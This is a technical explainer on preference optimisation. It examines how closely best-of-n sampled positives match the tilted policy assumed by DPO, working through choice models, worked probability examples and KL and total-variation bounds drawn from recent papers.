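# Best-of-n responses as positive samples in preference optimisation: how close the approximation is

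## What is a positive sample, and why is the best of n responses used as one?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses to it, one that a judge preferred (the positive) and one that the judge liked less (the negative). Training shifts the model towards the positives and away from the negatives. Developers do this late in training, after the model has learned to continue text and follow instructions. They use it mostly for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or sound handling of a risky request. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to this stage.

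The comparisons can come from people who read two responses and pick one. Often, developers instead have the model write several responses to each prompt, rate them with a second model, and keep the highest-rated one as the positive sample. That response is the best of n, where n is the number of responses written for the prompt.

### Policies, rewards and preferences

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes at that step. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different responses, each with its own probability. The model's policy, π(y | x), is this probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The policy at the start of preference optimisation is the base policy, π_ref, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers.

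The theory assigns every response a true reward r(x, y), a single number for its quality. Nobody observes this number. People can only observe which of two responses a judge prefers, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response with a reward one unit higher wins 73 per cent of comparisons, and one with a reward two units higher wins 88 per cent. The choice is partly random, so the worse response sometimes wins. Only the difference in reward matters, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities.

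A reward model is a neural network that estimates these rewards. Developers fit it to a set of comparisons so that the formula above gives high probability to the judges' choices. It then gives any response a rating, which is an estimate of the true reward and can be wrong. An AI judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses, also supplies ratings.

With a reward in hand, a developer could simply train the model to make the reward as large as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for holding back. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it learned from, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy:

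maximise (average reward under π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π/π_ref). The number λ sets the price of each unit of distance. This problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The tilted policy reweights each of the base policy's responses according to its reward, and dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the base policy, with rewards one unit apart. The tilted policy gives the better response 73 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 52.5 per cent at λ = 10, which is close to the base policy's 50 per cent. At λ = 0.1, the odds in favour of the better response are about 22,000 to one. The worse response keeps some probability at any positive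 λ, but a response that has zero probability under the base policy also has zero probability under the tilted policy, whatever its reward.

### The DPO loss

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too many to compute. Developers had therefore approached the tilted policy indirectly, by training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter way, direct preference optimisation or DPO. They rearranged the formula for the tilted policy so that it gives the reward:

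r(x, y) = λ log(π_λ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a preference through the two policies alone, and a developer can fit the policy straight to the comparisons. For a positive y⁺ and a negative y⁻, with π_θ for the model in training and β for the setting that takes the place of λ, the loss on one pair is

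loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Each step of training on this loss raises the probability of the positive and lowers that of the negative. The push is strong when the model favours the negative more than the base policy does, and it weakens as the model shifts towards the positive. At the start, the model equals the base policy, and the weight on every pair, which scales the push, is 0.5. Once the positive has doubled in probability and the negative has halved, the weight is 0.47 if β, the DPO strength, is 0.1, but 0.33 if β is 0.5. A larger β therefore makes the push fade after a smaller change, which keeps the model nearer to the base policy.

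The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the positive becomes less likely, if the negative's log-probability falls faster. A low loss also doesn't mean that the model is more likely to write the positive than the negative. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) checked the training pairs of models trained with DPO and found that the positive had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the pairs.

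The policy that minimises the DPO loss is the tilted policy with λ = β if the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough of them to cover the possible responses. Otherwise, λ and β can differ. β is a setting chosen by the developer, while λ describes how sharply a target distribution favours high reward.

### The usual recipe

In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues outlined, the base policy writes two responses to each prompt and a person picks the better one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, treat this as the smallest case of a more general procedure, which they call a common approach in practice:

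1. Sample n responses to a prompt from the base policy.
2. Rate them with a reward model, an AI judge or a person.
3. Keep the response with the highest rating as the positive.
4. Take the response with the lowest rating as the negative, or pick one at random from the other n − 1.
5. Repeat for many thousands of prompts, and train on the resulting pairs with DPO or one of its relatives.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one as conventional practice. It gives five as the working value of n and traces this to Meng and colleagues, who sampled five responses per prompt and scored them with PairRM, a small public reward model. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the method MC-PO, used six. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used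 sixteen as the baseline for testing a sampling scheme that needs less compute, and repeated the cycle of sampling and training seven times, each time with fresh responses from the latest version of the model.

Recipes from 2026 are similar. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account, for a family of open models for Japanese and English. Its developers sampled four responses per prompt and used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to grade each for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They kept a pair only if the top grade was above 6, the bottom grade was at least two points lower, and neither response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger, and they trained with β = 0.5. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also uses four responses, while *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through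 Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses five, with β = 0.1. *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, uses only two responses but samples them from the current model throughout training.

| Work | n | Source of the ratings | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ministral 3* | 2 | Pairwise reward model | The other response |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 4 | AI judge, grades 1–10 | Lowest |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 4 | AI judge, combined with language and length criteria | Lowest of the other three |
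| Meng and colleagues | 5 | Reward model | Lowest |
| Chen and colleagues | 6 | AI judge, two responses at a time | Random, for the standard methods |
| Wan and colleagues | 16 | Reward model | Lowest |

The positive in these recipes sometimes departs from a strict maximum over draws from the base policy. Whole-number grades produce ties, which the LLM-jp-4 developers broke at random. The CantoneseLLM developers required the positive to have a longer final answer than the negative, and moved to the next-best candidate if the top one failed. Many recipes also sample at a temperature other than 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Meng and colleagues sampled at 0.8, which favours likely tokens slightly more. If the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, the sampler uses about 85 and 15. Chen and colleagues drew two responses at each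 of three temperatures. The DPO loss, however, normally uses the probabilities at temperature 1. These departures are small compared with the choice of the maximum itself, but exact formulas for the best of n leave them out.

### Why developers choose it

The most obvious reason to rate responses automatically is the cost of human labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many teams new to this kind of training skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model, because good human data is hard to collect and there is little public knowledge about how to do it. The CantoneseLLM developers say they lacked the resources for human labels. Automatic ratings also make a larger n practical. Generating sixteen responses to each of the 7,500 mathematics problems in the training set that Wan and colleagues drew on would produce 120,000 responses a round,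 which a reward model can score but a team of annotators would struggle to read.

Pukdee and colleagues point out that the method also requires only some way of identifying the best response in the batch, so the scores themselves can remain unknown. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran a knockout tournament in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model than the one being trained, compared two responses at a time until one was left. With six responses, this takes five comparisons. Where scores do exist, their scale doesn't matter, because any transformation that preserves their order leaves the same response on top. This is useful because a grade of 8 from an AI judge has no fixed meaning in units of true reward.

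Public preference datasets often contain text from other models that the model in training might rarely write. Meng and colleagues generated their own pairs to reduce this mismatch and bring training closer to "on-policy", meaning learning from a model's own current output. Lambert describes the advantage of on-policy data as an important assumption behind how developers collect preferences, and it is better read as an assumption than as a law. With the recipe, both responses are at least ones the model can already produce.

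Some developers also train on the best of n responses so that they don't have to generate n candidates for every answer once the model is in use. Picking the best of n is a good way to improve a model's answers without any training, but it multiplies the computation for each answer by n. The answer also can't be shown as the model writes it, because selection has to wait for complete candidates. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a voice system for which that delay was unworkable. The system's developers used DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates so that a single response would come closer to the quality that picking the best of several had provided.

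### A maximum in place of a random draw

None of these reasons establishes that the best of n is the positive sample the theory requires. Chen and colleagues derive the DPO loss as an approximate way of fitting a probability model to observations. In that derivation, the positive is an observation drawn at random from the optimal policy (the tilted policy), and the negative is a sample that helps to estimate the sum Z(x). They acknowledge that the optimal policy is generally unknown and propose drawing the positive from the model being fitted instead. In their experiments, however, they use the top-ranked response as the positive.

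The prompt with two equally likely responses shows how the best of n can differ from a draw from the tilted policy. With rewards one unit apart and λ = 1, a draw from the tilted policy is the better response 73 per cent of the time. With perfect ratings, the best of five is the better response unless all five samples are the worse one, which makes it the better response 97 per cent of the time. If the gap in reward shrinks to a tenth of a unit, the tilted policy's probability of giving the better response falls to 52.5 per cent, and if the gap grows to ten units, it rises above 99.99 per cent. The figure for the best of five stays at 97 per cent in both cases, because it depends on the order of the rewards and not on their size. Real prompts have an enormous number of possible responses and real ratings contain errors, so this example does not settle how good a substitute the maximum is for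 the random draw in practice.

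## What is the probability that a response beats all alternatives?

A response can beat all its alternatives by being a judge's pick from the whole set, by winning a separate comparison with each rival, or by having the highest true reward. These events have different probabilities, so the distribution of positive samples depends on which one is used to choose them. In the theory behind DPO, the positive is a judge's partly random pick from a very large set. Best-of-n with perfect ratings instead selects the response with the highest true reward in a small set.

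### Why the source of the positive matters

Chen and colleagues fit their probability model to draws y₀ from the tilted policy by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The model is

p_θ(y | x) = μ(y | x) · exp(r_θ(x, y)) / Z_θ(x), where r_θ(x, y) = β log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

Here r_θ is the implicit reward of the model being trained, and μ is any distribution a developer can sample from, such as the base policy. The negative log-likelihood of one observation is −r_θ(x, y₀) + log Z_θ(x). r_θ is easy to compute, but Z_θ is again a sum over every possible response.

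The way round this is to estimate Z_θ from a few samples. Take y₀ together with M further responses from μ, and average exp(r_θ) over all M + 1. Apart from a constant that does not affect training, the loss becomes

loss = −log [ exp(r_θ(x, y₀)) / Σᵢ exp(r_θ(x, yᵢ)) ], with i running from 0 to M

This is the loss of a classifier that has to pick y₀ out of M + 1 responses. With M = 1, the fraction equals σ(r_θ(x, y₀) − r_θ(x, y₁)), and the loss is exactly the DPO loss. The derivation does not require the negative to be a bad response, and Chen and colleagues use this to argue for negatives that the current model finds likely.

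The derivation places a much stricter requirement on the positive sample y₀, which must come from the tilted policy π_λ. In the 2025 preprint's proof, y₀ is shuffled with M samples from μ, and a classifier has to identify which response came from π_λ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was response i is proportional to π_λ(yᵢ | x)/μ(yᵢ | x). If μ is the base policy, this ratio equals exp(r/λ) up to a constant, so a classifier that does this task well has learned the true reward.

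If the positive comes from some other distribution, the same steps work, but the logarithm of a different ratio replaces the reward. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses one unit apart, the odds that the best of five samples is the better response are 31 to 1. If the negatives are independent draws from the base policy, the classifier learns a reward gap of log 31, or about 3.4, whether the true gap is 1 or 0.1.

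The same algebra shows that the ideal positives are far more varied than the trained model's answers. With positives from the tilted policy at choice temperature λ and negatives from the base policy, the loss is lowest when β log(π_θ/π_ref) equals r/λ plus a constant. The trained model is then the tilted policy at temperature λβ. When λ = 1, this temperature is β, which is the standard DPO result. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the ideal positive is the better response only 73 per cent of the time, while the trained model's odds of giving that response are about 22,000 to one.

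Chen and colleagues justify drawing y₀ from p_θ instead of the unknown tilted policy by proving that this makes the sampled estimate of the gradient of log Z_θ unbiased. The preprint, but not the version published at AAAI 2026, also includes an online algorithm based on this result. The algorithm samples several responses from the current policy and uses the most preferred one as y₀, so the positive sample is a best-of-n response rather than a single draw from p_θ.

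The gradient of the loss suggests why the algorithm needs a judge to select the most preferred response. The gradient is −∇r_θ(x, y₀) plus the average of ∇r_θ over p_θ. If y₀ is drawn from p_θ, the two terms cancel on average and the model learns nothing. All the information about preferences therefore comes from the judge's selection. But the selection also changes the distribution of y₀, so the proof no longer applies to the algorithm.

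### Losses built on the winner of a set

The classifier loss above has the same form as InfoNCE, the standard loss in contrastive learning, where a model learns to pick the matching item from among mismatched ones. Papers that apply it to preferences differ in how they define the positive. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition close to that of Chen and colleagues, in which positives are draws from a "preferred language model" that reweights the base policy. Other papers define the positive as the response that a judge prefers to all the others in a set.

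*STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions with many constraints, is a clear case. It describes its setting as a "winner-takes-all" choice, in which one response wins and the losers have no order among themselves. The probability of the win is

P(y₀ beats y₁, …, y_M) = exp(r(x, y₀)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))

The same formula appears in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2024), where the candidates are items to recommend, and in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). In both, it comes from the Plackett–Luce model of rankings, in which a judge picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(r). Rafailov and colleagues had already derived a version of DPO for complete rankings, which reduces to the usual one when there are two responses.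 If only the winner is known, the recommendation paper adds up the probabilities of all rankings that start with it, of which there are six when there are four responses. The probabilities of the possible orders of the remaining responses sum to one, which leaves the formula above.

The formula describes a random choice, but some preference data are not produced by one. STAIF's developers generate the positive from the full instruction and check that it meets the constraints. They then generate three negatives from altered instructions: one with half of the soft constraints removed, one with all of them removed, and one with their meaning inverted. The positive therefore wins by construction, whereas the softmax would give each negative some chance of winning.

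*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) instead derives its loss, InfoNCA, from InfoNCE without assuming a Plackett–Luce judge, and uses a rating for every response. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the gradient, which for each response is the share the model currently gives that response minus a target share. The target shares are a softmax over the ratings. On average, this has the same effect as drawing one positive at random with the target shares as probabilities. Always using the top-rated response as the positive instead sets its target share to one and all the others to zero.

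### A judge's pick from the whole set

The softmax also has a derivation from how people choose. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the judge takes the option with the highest total. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, give the general definition. For a set of responses with true rewards rᵢ and noise gᵢ, it is

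uᵢ = rᵢ + λgᵢ, and P(i is the top choice) = P(uᵢ > uⱼ for every other j in the set)

The probability that a response beats all alternatives, called the top-choice probability, depends on the distribution of the noise. It is given by the softmax if the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with P(g ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)).

For λ = 1 the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that response i has utility t. Each rival j falls below t with probability exp(−e^(rⱼ − t)). Multiply these probabilities together, multiply by the density of uᵢ at t, which is e^(rᵢ − t) · exp(−e^(rᵢ − t)), and integrate over t. Substituting v = e^(−t) turns the integral into

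∫ e^(rᵢ) · exp(−v Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)) dv = e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ), for v from 0 to infinity

For any other λ, divide the rewards by λ first. With two responses, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

Under this formula, the odds between two responses depend only on their own rewards, so adding a third response lowers both probabilities by the same proportion. This property, Luce's choice axiom, is convenient but restrictive. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, report Yellott's 1977 result that if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise leads to the Plackett–Luce model. Other noise can give very different probabilities. For example, if the noise is uniform between −½ and ½, a response that is one unit better always wins.

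To get from a finite set to the tilted policy, let the set consist of n samples from the base policy and let the judge pick one with these softmax probabilities. This is soft best of n. The probability that the picked response is y is

π_ref(y | x) · E[ exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Aₙ ]

where Aₙ is the average of exp(r/λ) over y and n − 1 fresh samples. As n grows, Aₙ settles down to Z(x), the average of exp(r/λ) over the whole base policy, and the expression becomes the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) states this limit for any fixed λ. With two equally likely responses one unit apart and λ = 1, the picked response is the better one 62 per cent of the time at n = 2 and 69 per cent at n = 5, on the way to 73 per cent.

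A draw from the tilted policy is a response that beats all alternatives, if the alternatives are the responses the base policy might write, weighted by their probability, and the judge's noise follows a Gumbel distribution.

### Winning every separate comparison

A judge could instead compare a response with each of its rivals, one pair at a time. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain the difference with desserts. Suppose a person prefers a brownie to fruitcake and fruitcake to ice cream. If both judgements come from a single look at all three, the person must also prefer the brownie to ice cream. This no longer follows if each comparison is a new judgement with its own noise, because the fruitcake may have seemed better in one comparison than in the other.

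With fresh Gumbel noise each time, the probability that response i wins all its comparisons is a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities:

P(i wins every comparison) = Πⱼ σ((rᵢ − rⱼ)/λ), over every other j in the set

For a single pair, this equals the top-choice probability. We therefore cannot tell from isolated pairs which of the two processes produced the data, because they differ only with three or more responses.

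It also grows with the size of the set. A response that wins a share w of its comparisons against random samples from the base policy wins n − 1 of them in a row with probability w^(n−1), which falls faster with n when w is low. In the two-response example, w is 0.62 for the better response and 0.38 for the worse one. Among responses that win all four comparisons in a set of five, 87 per cent are the better one. That share approaches 100 per cent as n grows, while the share for a single pick from the whole set levels off at 73 per cent.

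### Having the highest true reward

The best of n, with perfect ratings, involves no noise in the judgement at all. A response with quantile F has a higher true reward than one fresh sample with probability F, and a higher true reward than n − 1 independent fresh samples with probability F^(n−1). Any of the n samples can turn out to be the winner, so the best of n has the distribution

π_ref(y | x) · n · F(y)^(n−1)

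*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the best-of-n distribution for the case where no two responses have the same reward and each response has a negligible probability. In this case, the distribution is exactly the base policy reweighted by the probability of beating n − 1 fresh samples on true reward, multiplied by n so that the probabilities add up to one.

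The BoNBoN paper points out that the tilted policy and the best-of-n policy both multiply the base policy by a weight that increases with reward, exp(r/λ) for the tilted policy and F^(n−1) for best-of-n. Both weights depend on the order of the rewards, but only exp(r/λ) also depends on their size.

### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses with true rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, the base policy generates each with probability one quarter, and λ = 1. The first two columns of probabilities in the table are calculated for a judge who sees each of the four responses once. The last column is calculated for the best of four random samples, which may include repeats.

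| True reward | Judge's pick from the whole set | Wins all three comparisons (rescaled to add up to 1) | Best of four samples, perfect ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Because the base policy is uniform here, the judge picks each response with the same probability as the tilted policy does. These probabilities are e², e¹, e⁰ and e^(−1) (7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37), each divided by their sum, 11.48.

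When the comparisons are made separately, the best response wins all three with probability 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.95, or 0.61. The probabilities for all four responses add up to only 0.81, because in the other 19 per cent of cases every response loses at least once. The column therefore needs rescaling.

Separate comparisons disadvantage weak responses most. The judge picks the response with reward −1 from the whole set about 3 per cent of the time, but that response wins three separate comparisons only about 0.15 per cent of the time before rescaling. It needs to be lucky in all three comparisons, while one large piece of luck can put it above all its rivals when the judge chooses from the whole set.

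In this example the best of four is close to the judge's pick, but that depends on the size of the rewards and on n. If all the rewards were three times as large, the judge would pick the best response 95 per cent of the time, while the best of four would still be that response 68 per cent of the time. If n were 16 and the rewards were unchanged, the best of n would be that response 99 per cent of the time, while the tilted policy would remain at 64 per cent.

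The randomness also has a different source. With perfect ratings, the best of n is random only because the batch is random, so a weak response wins when the batch contains no stronger one. If the batch always contained each of the four responses once, the one with reward 2 would always win. In the random utility model, the judge can see the best response and still choose another.

### Cyclic preferences

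So far, we have assumed that each response has a single true reward. This rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Random noise can still produce an occasional cycle among individual judgements, as in the 19 per cent of cases without a winner. Collecting more data averages out these cycles, but not cycles in the underlying probabilities.

Suppose that each response in the cycle beats the next 80 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model could fit this only if A had a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every pair. DPO on such data would leave the three responses in the same proportions as in the base policy, even though the judge clearly prefers one response in each pair.

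"The highest true reward" then has no meaning, and the result of a search for the best response depends on how the search proceeds. If A meets B first in a knockout like the one Chen and colleagues use to rank candidates, and the winner meets C, then C wins the knockout 68 per cent of the time, and A and B win it 16 per cent of the time each. If B and C met first instead, A would win 68 per cent of the time.

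Top-choice probabilities are well defined even when pairwise preferences are cyclic. If three equally large groups of judges rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each judge is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. Each response is the favourite of one third. A model that gives each response a single reward with independent noise cannot produce both these top-choice probabilities and the pairwise results. For such cases, Benavoli and Azzimonti describe modelling preference as a function of both options instead of giving each its own score. This approach can represent cycles, but when preferences are consistent, it needs a lot of data to learn that.

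### Doubts about the softmax at the top

Even without cycles, the softmax may misdescribe how a judge chooses among very good responses. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about InfoNCE in general. It shows that in a large set, under certain conditions, an option's chance of being the top choice is proportional to the probability that its utility exceeds a high threshold. That chance therefore depends on how fast the upper tail of the noise distribution falls off.

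With Gumbel noise, one more unit of reward multiplies the probability of exceeding a high threshold by practically the same factor whatever the threshold, which gives the softmax. With Gaussian noise, the factor rises with the threshold, so the choice favours high-reward responses more strongly as the set grows and does not settle at a tilted policy with a fixed λ. If utilities have an upper bound, the probability that a response is the top choice can instead be proportional to a negative power of a measure of the distance to that bound. The paper calls this the Weibull case.

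The difference could matter for an AI judge that gives grades up to 10. Under the softmax with λ = 1, a response graded half a point higher than another is 1.65 times as likely to win, anywhere on the scale. If a response's weight is instead the inverse square of its distance from 10, a response graded 9.5 is four times as likely to win as one graded 9, while a response graded 5.5 is only 1.23 times as likely to win as one graded 5.

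Erol and colleagues tested the idea on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network uses to represent an image or a sentence. The similarity between two embeddings cannot exceed one, and the highest similarities among mismatched items became rarer towards that limit in the way the Weibull case predicts. A loss that blends the two rules improved results on five image benchmarks and on sentence embeddings. The researchers caution that a bounded scale does not by itself imply the Weibull rule, and they recommend using a blend that adapts to the data rather than replacing the softmax in general.

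None of these tests used preferences between language-model responses, so it is not known how far judges of such responses depart from the softmax. If they do depart from it, the tilted policy itself only approximates the probability that a judge would pick a response over all others. The formula for the best of n with perfect ratings would not change, because it contains no assumption about the judge's noise.

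## How close is the best of n to that probability when the ratings are exact?

If the ratings equal the true rewards, the best of n is the best response in its batch. We can measure its distance from the theory's positive sample in two ways. We can fix a batch and compare the top response with a judge's softmax pick from the same batch, or we can average over all the batches the base policy might produce and compare the resulting positives with the tilted policy. The two measures can differ greatly for the same prompt.

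Both use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It equals the sum of the amounts by which one distribution exceeds the other, taken over the outcomes where it is larger.

### Inside one batch

Best-of-n gives the top response in the batch a probability of one, while the softmax gives it a smaller weight w. The distance between the two is 1 − w, which is also how often the judge would have picked another response. In the earlier example with rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, the distance is 0.36 at λ = 1 and 0.14 at λ = 0.5.

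The distance is small when one response is clearly ahead. If the leader's reward is Δ higher than that of n − 1 equal rivals, then

1 − w = (n − 1)e^(−Δ/λ) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ/λ))

The best response must lead the others by 4.0λ in a batch of four, or 5.7λ in a batch of sixteen, to bring the distance down to 0.05. When two responses tie for best, the distance is at least 0.5, although choosing either one loses no quality.

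At a fixed λ, larger batches usually make the distance larger. Suppose that rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, that λ = 1, and that each response in the batch has the average reward for its rank. The distance is then 0.24 for two responses, 0.47 for four, 0.64 for eight and 0.76 for sixteen. It grows because the gap between the top two rewards shrinks, from 0.73 at n = 4 to 0.48 at n = 16, and because more responses share the remaining probability. In a batch of a thousand, the judge would pick the top response only about 2 per cent of the time.

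### Averaged over batches

As the previous section showed, best-of-n reweights the base policy according to each response's quantile F, the share of base-policy responses whose reward is no higher than its own. If no single response has a noticeable probability, F is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, and the best of n has the distribution

π_n(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · n · F(y)^(n−1)

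Real responses can have noticeable probabilities, and a batch can contain the same one twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact formula for responses with distinct rewards, Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F⁻ is the share of base-policy responses with strictly lower reward. For the best response in the four-response example, this is 1 − 0.75⁴, the 0.68 given earlier.

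Averaged over batches, the best of four in that example is 0.06 away from the tilted policy at λ = 1, compared with 0.36 inside a batch that contains each response once. The averaged distance is smaller because variation between batches spreads the positives about as widely as the judge's noise would. At λ = 0.5, the distance inside that batch falls to 0.14, but the averaged distance rises to 0.18, because the judge would almost always pick the best response and 32 per cent of random batches don't contain it.

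The ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the base policy depends only on the response's rank. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the ratio from samples, without the model's probabilities. If a response outscores 90 of 100 fresh samples, F is about 0.9, and best-of-eight makes the response about 8 × 0.9⁷ = 3.8 times as likely as it is under the base policy. Computing the corresponding ratio for the tilted policy, exp(r/λ)/Z(x), also requires a value for λ and rewards with a meaningful scale.

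### When the two distributions are equal

The best-of-n formula becomes a tilted policy if we write the power as an exponential:

n · F^(n−1) = n · exp((n − 1) log F)

The best-of-n distribution is the base policy tilted by the reward log F, with λ = 1/(n − 1). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) points out that best-of-n therefore exactly solves the usual problem of maximising reward with a KL penalty, if the reward is log F, the logarithm of the quantile. The number of samples sets the strength of the penalty, so λ is 0.25 for best-of-five and 0.067 for best-of-sixteen.

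The normalising constant can be checked separately. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which describes a training method that replaces rewards with functions of their quantiles, gives Z = λ/(λ + 1) for the log quantile. When λ = 1/(n − 1), Z is 1/n, and dividing by Z gives the factor n in the density.

Measured by log quantile, a response gains 2.3 in value when it moves from the 1st to the 10th percentile, but less than 0.1 when it moves from the 90th to the 99th. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-n pushes strongly away from bad responses and much less towards excellent ones.

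Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out which true rewards make the match exact. If no two responses tie and the reward varies continuously, exp(r/λ) has to be proportional to F^(n−1). Taking logarithms and solving for F gives

F(r) = exp((r − b)/(λ(n − 1))), for rewards r up to a maximum b

For a continuous reward, the two distributions are equal if and only if the reward has a ceiling and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution with mean λ(n − 1). Most responses then lie fairly close to the ceiling, with a long tail of poor ones. Even then, each n matches only one value of λ. For example, if responses are on average 4 units below the ceiling, best-of-five matches λ = 1 and best-of-nine matches λ = 0.5.

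With a finite number of possible responses, the match is close but not exact. For d equally likely responses with rewards spaced according to the same rule, Balasundaram and Rameshwar showed that the KL divergence between the two distributions shrinks as n/(8(n − 2)d²). For n = 10 and d = 100 this is about 0.00002. The number of possible responses is therefore rarely the reason for a mismatch, and the shape of the reward distribution matters far more.

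They also proved that if the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on neighbouring tokens, the KL divergence per token goes to zero as responses get longer, whatever the shape. An earlier theorem required independent tokens. But n has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.1 nats of divergence from the base policy per token (a nat is the unit of KL when logarithms are natural), a 500-token response would need e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, samples. A small divergence per token can also be large over the whole response, since 0.002 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to 1 nat. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about the best of four or sixteen.

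Best-of-n can still come close to the tilted policy when rewards are distributed differently. Suppose the true reward is the quantile F itself, so that rewards are spread evenly over a range. The tilted policy then weights responses by exp(cF), while best-of-n weights them by F^(n−1). According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, the exponential weighting has the highest possible win rate against the base policy at any given KL divergence, and best-of-n falls short of it by less than one percentage point. The calculated total variation distance between the two policies at equal KL is 0.07 for n = 2 and 0.04 for n = 8.

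Best of n gets even closer to the tilted policy when the number of samples is random. In Best-of-Poisson, introduced in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), that number varies between uses according to a Poisson distribution. The winner's quantile F then has density (1 + μF)·exp(μ(F − 1)), where μ sets the average number of samples. This density contains the exponential directly, and the paper reports a practically negligible KL gap to a tilted policy with the same average reward.

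### Distance from the base policy

For the best of n, the KL divergence from the base policy has a simple upper limit. The average of log F for the winner is −1/n, so the average of log(n·F^(n−1)) is

log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had treated it as the exact value. They also proved that the divergence approaches this bound when no response has a high probability, and that the win rate against the base policy is at most n/(n + 1), the average quantile of the winner.

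*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), a paper on forecasting how much human-rated quality improves when selection favours high automatic scores, adds a measure of concentration.

 Its formula, (2n − 1)/n², gives the share of the base policy's variety that remains after selection.

| n | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Win rate, at most | Remaining variety |
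|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 44% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% | 23% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 12% |

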